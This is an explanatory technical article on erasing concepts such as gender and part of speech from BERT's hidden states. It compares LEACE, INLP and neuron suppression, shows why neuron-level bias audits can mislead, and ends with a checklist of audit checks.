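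*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves why this works. If all the class averages are equal, a linear classifier's average score is the same for every class. No linear classifier can then do better than one that ignores the hidden state, for any convex loss, including those normally used to train linear probes. Conversely, if no linear classifier can do better than that, the class averages must be equal.

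Their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes the averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible. For two classes, its formula simplifies to

h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where μ is the overall average and Σ is now the covariance of all the hidden states. Like mean projection, LEACE moves each hidden state only along δ, but it uses the correlations between neurons to decide how far. Neurons whose averages are the same for men and women don't change at all. The method would therefore edit just 50 neurons if the averages differed on only those 50, and an auditor doesn't have to assume in advance that they do.

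Ravfogel et al. and Belrose et al. both tested their methods on short online biographies labelled with the subject's gender and profession. They took the final CLS state from BERT without fine-tuning, removed information about gender from it, and trained a classifier to predict the profession. To measure bias, they compared how often the classifier correctly identified the profession of women and men in each profession, such as female and male nurses, and took the root mean square of these gaps across all professions.

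| | Profession accuracy | Gap between men and women | Correlation of the gap with the share of women in the profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before INLP | 80.9% | 0.184 | 0.883 |
| After INLP | 75.2% | 0.095 | 0.470 |
| Before LEACE | 79.3% | 0.198 | 0.867 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 | 0.392 |
| After LEACE, profession classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 | not given |

After LEACE, linear classifiers could predict gender only at chance. LEACE removed one direction from BERT, while INLP used 300 classifiers and removed one direction for each. That probably explains why accuracy on professions fell more with INLP.

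As the last row shows, refitting the profession classifier on the edited states brought back most of the gap, even though those states no longer contained any linear information about gender across the whole dataset. Auditors therefore can't infer equal treatment from the absence of that information, because a classifier can treat men and women differently within a profession without being able to tell them apart overall.

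### Removing parts of speech and measuring the damage

Amnesic probing erases a property from BERT's representations to test whether the model relies on it when predicting words. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove a linguistic property from BERT-base's final hidden states, then measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives their results for unmasked text, where the input includes every word and BERT gets about 94% right before any removal.

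| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Words right after removal | Words right after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part-of-speech tags (45) | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags (12) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

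In each case, the probe's accuracy fell to that of always guessing the most common label. A good probe score is not evidence that BERT uses the information. In the last row, a probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing this information did not harm word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers instead.

The first row is hard to interpret because removing 738 of 768 dimensions would ruin almost any model. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the experiment with all three erasure methods.

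| Tags and method | Directions removed | Probe accuracy after | Words right after removal | Words right after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse tags, INLP | 240 | 33.9% | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Coarse tags, mean projection | 12 | 24.1% | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| Coarse tags, LEACE | 12 | 25.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Fine tags, INLP | 765 | 10.8% | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Fine tags, mean projection | 45 | 16.7% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
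| Fine tags, LEACE | 45 | 16.3% | 71.0% | 94.0% |

Always guessing the most common label gives 31.8% accuracy for the coarse tags and 13.2% for the fine ones, so all the methods removed nearly everything a linear probe could use. With INLP, removing fine tags or dependency labels did less damage than removing random directions, because removing 765 random directions leaves only three dimensions. The comparison is informative with 45 directions, where removing part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 23 to 29 points and removing random directions barely lowered it.

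Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also zeroed random neurons, one for each direction a method had removed, and got the same results as when they removed random directions. A typical neuron therefore seems to matter no more for word prediction than a random direction, although the best neurons for a label could still be exceptions.

Erasing a concept from one layer may not keep it out of later layers. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech tags from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. Later layers evidently rebuilt the information from the surrounding words or from non-linear traces. Belrose and colleagues therefore suggest erasing a concept before every layer, refitting the eraser each time. In Pythia-160M, erasing part of speech this way raised the prediction error from 0.90 to 2.79 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces raised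 it only to 0.99.

### Suppressing "bias neurons"

Other work tries to reduce social bias by switching off individual units. *The Devil is in the Neurons* (2024) uses gradients to find units responsible for biased predictions in pre-trained language models and sets them to zero. *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) builds on Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons, which are feed-forward units. It reports that suppressing small sets of units reduces stereotyped predictions with little harm to performance on software-engineering tasks, and concludes that bias is "localized rather than diffuse".

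Selecting single units makes more sense in the feed-forward layers than in the hidden state, because the activation function acts on each feed-forward unit separately. But suppressing units can change BERT's predictions without removing the information from its hidden states. If suppressing a few units makes BERT less likely to complete "The nurse said that" with "she", a classifier trained on the hidden states may still be able to identify gender. An auditor would have to train new probes on the hidden states after the suppression before claiming that the information is gone.

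Suppressing neurons can also remove more than the bias. *GKnow* (2026) zeroes neurons that contribute to stereotyped predictions, then tests the models on sentences where gender is a matter of fact. The models became significantly less reliable on those sentences and sometimes switched to the wrong gender. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) finds a similar overlap in newer language models, where some of the neurons that contribute to gender bias also support ordinary tasks.

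*GRADIEND* (2025) changes BERT using a learned gender feature and compares the result with INLP and SentDebias, which both remove directions. This comparison doesn't settle whether neurons or directions are the better target, because the learned feature isn't a set of neurons. A fair test would remove gender from the same hidden states, once through neurons and once through directions, adjust both removals until new probes predict gender equally badly, and then compare the damage to other tasks.

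### What erasing a direction leaves behind

The most basic weakness of erasing directions is that an eraser depends on the text used to fit it. LEACE equalises the class averages exactly on its training examples, but not necessarily on new text. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that INLP can leave a classifier biased if its training data aren't representative. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the corpora they compared occupy largely separate regions of BERT's space, and they caution against using directions to reduce bias in sentence models without checking several datasets. For example, an eraser fitted to biographies could miss how BERT represents gender in job applications.

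A concept can also remain within subgroups. Suppose 80% of nurses are women, 80% of surgeons are men, and there are equal numbers of each profession. After erasure, one coordinate has these average values:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0 | 1 |
| Surgeons | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| Everyone | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The averages for men and women are equal over the whole dataset, so the usual test detects no difference. But women score one point higher than men among nurses alone and among surgeons alone.

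He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this is unavoidable in general. If a two-valued task label and a two-valued sensitive attribute are associated, no edit can make the average vectors for the attribute's two values equal both overall and within each task label without removing all linear information about the task. In four image models, the attribute could still be predicted among examples with the same task label after LEACE. They did not test BERT, but the proof applies to any vectors and probably explains why the gap returned when Belrose and colleagues refitted their profession classifier. Ravfogel and colleagues had tried to prevent this by training each gender classifier on biographies from a single, randomly chosen profession.

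A linear probe can also miss information that a non-linear classifier would find. If men and women have the same average on some coordinate but women's values vary three times as widely, a linear probe trained in the usual way will miss the difference. A classifier that uses the distance from the average will be right 74% of the time. Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar gap when they tried to remove gender from GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

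BERT's own layers are non-linear, so they could use such traces too. *Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses this by using the gradients of a neural-network probe to decide what to remove. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any method can protect against every non-linear classifier without destroying useful information, unless we know in detail how the data arose.

### "No neuron responds to gender, so BERT doesn't represent it"

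This claim is the weakest of the three because it would require every concept in BERT to have its own neuron. In the random-direction model, an auditor would find no neuron that responds clearly to the concept. The typical neuron predicts it with 54% accuracy and the best with 62%, while a linear probe on all the neurons reaches 99.4%.

Whether a neuron counts as responding to a concept can depend on sample size. Suppose the auditor compares each neuron's average for the two classes, using a 5% significance test corrected for testing 768 neurons. The expected results for a concept along a random direction, with the same separation as before, are as follows.

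| Examples of each class | Neurons that pass the test |
|---|---|
| 20 | usually none |
| 100 | about 11 |
| 1,000 | about 260 |
| 10,000 | about 580 |

The concept is the same in every row. With 20 examples, the auditor might conclude that BERT doesn't represent it; with 100, that a handful of neurons are dedicated to it; and with 10,000, that almost every neuron represents it.

Looking at top-ranked sentences is no safer than looking at averages, because a topic the sentences share can hide a grammatical feature or a reference to gender. The auditor also can't find a response to something that never varies in the test sentences.

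A failed linear probe on the full hidden state is much better evidence that a concept is absent than a failed search for neurons, but it does not rule out non-linear encodings. Auditors can realistically claim that particular kinds of classifier, trained on a stated amount of text, could not predict the concept from any layer. If the concern is whether BERT's decisions depend on gender, it is more useful to test those decisions directly by swapping "he" for "she" in otherwise identical applications and checking whether the output changes.

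### Checks for a neuron-level audit

Each of the following checks guards against a specific way of being wrong:

- **Compare with rotated axes.** Otherwise, the largest entries of an arbitrary direction can pass for special neurons. Rescale the neurons first so that outliers don't distort the comparison, rotate the hidden states at random, and repeat the whole search on the new axes. If the best neuron doesn't beat the best axis in at least 95 of 100 rotations, there is little reason to single it out. The same goes for removal, where deleting the 50 best neurons should leave a new probe with clearly less than deleting the 50 best rotated axes does.

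- **Use several corpora.** A neuron's apparent meaning can change with the text, and so can the direction an eraser removes. At least one corpus should resemble what the deployed system will read. The auditor should also test within groups, such as nurses alone, because equal averages overall can hide differences inside each group.

- **Train a second probe.** As Antverg and Belinkov found, a suitable probe can make a bad ranking look good. A ranking should therefore hold up with a probe that played no part in producing it. After a removal, the auditor needs newly trained probes, both linear and non-linear, because an old probe can fail simply from receiving zeros it has never seen.

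- **Intervene on the model.** Phrase boundaries are easy to read from BERT's last layer, but removing them there does no damage. An intervention needs a control that changes equally many random neurons or directions by the same total amount. Zeroing alone isn't enough, because shifting neurons can change a prediction that zeroing them leaves intact.

- **Repeat the audit on several training runs.** Neuron numbers are accidents of training, as BERT's outliers illustrate, so a list of "gender neurons" applies to one set of weights. A general claim about BERT needs the same pattern in models trained from different random starts, whatever the indices. For a single deployed system, the version to audit is the fine-tuned one, because fine-tuning can change how well single neurons predict a property.
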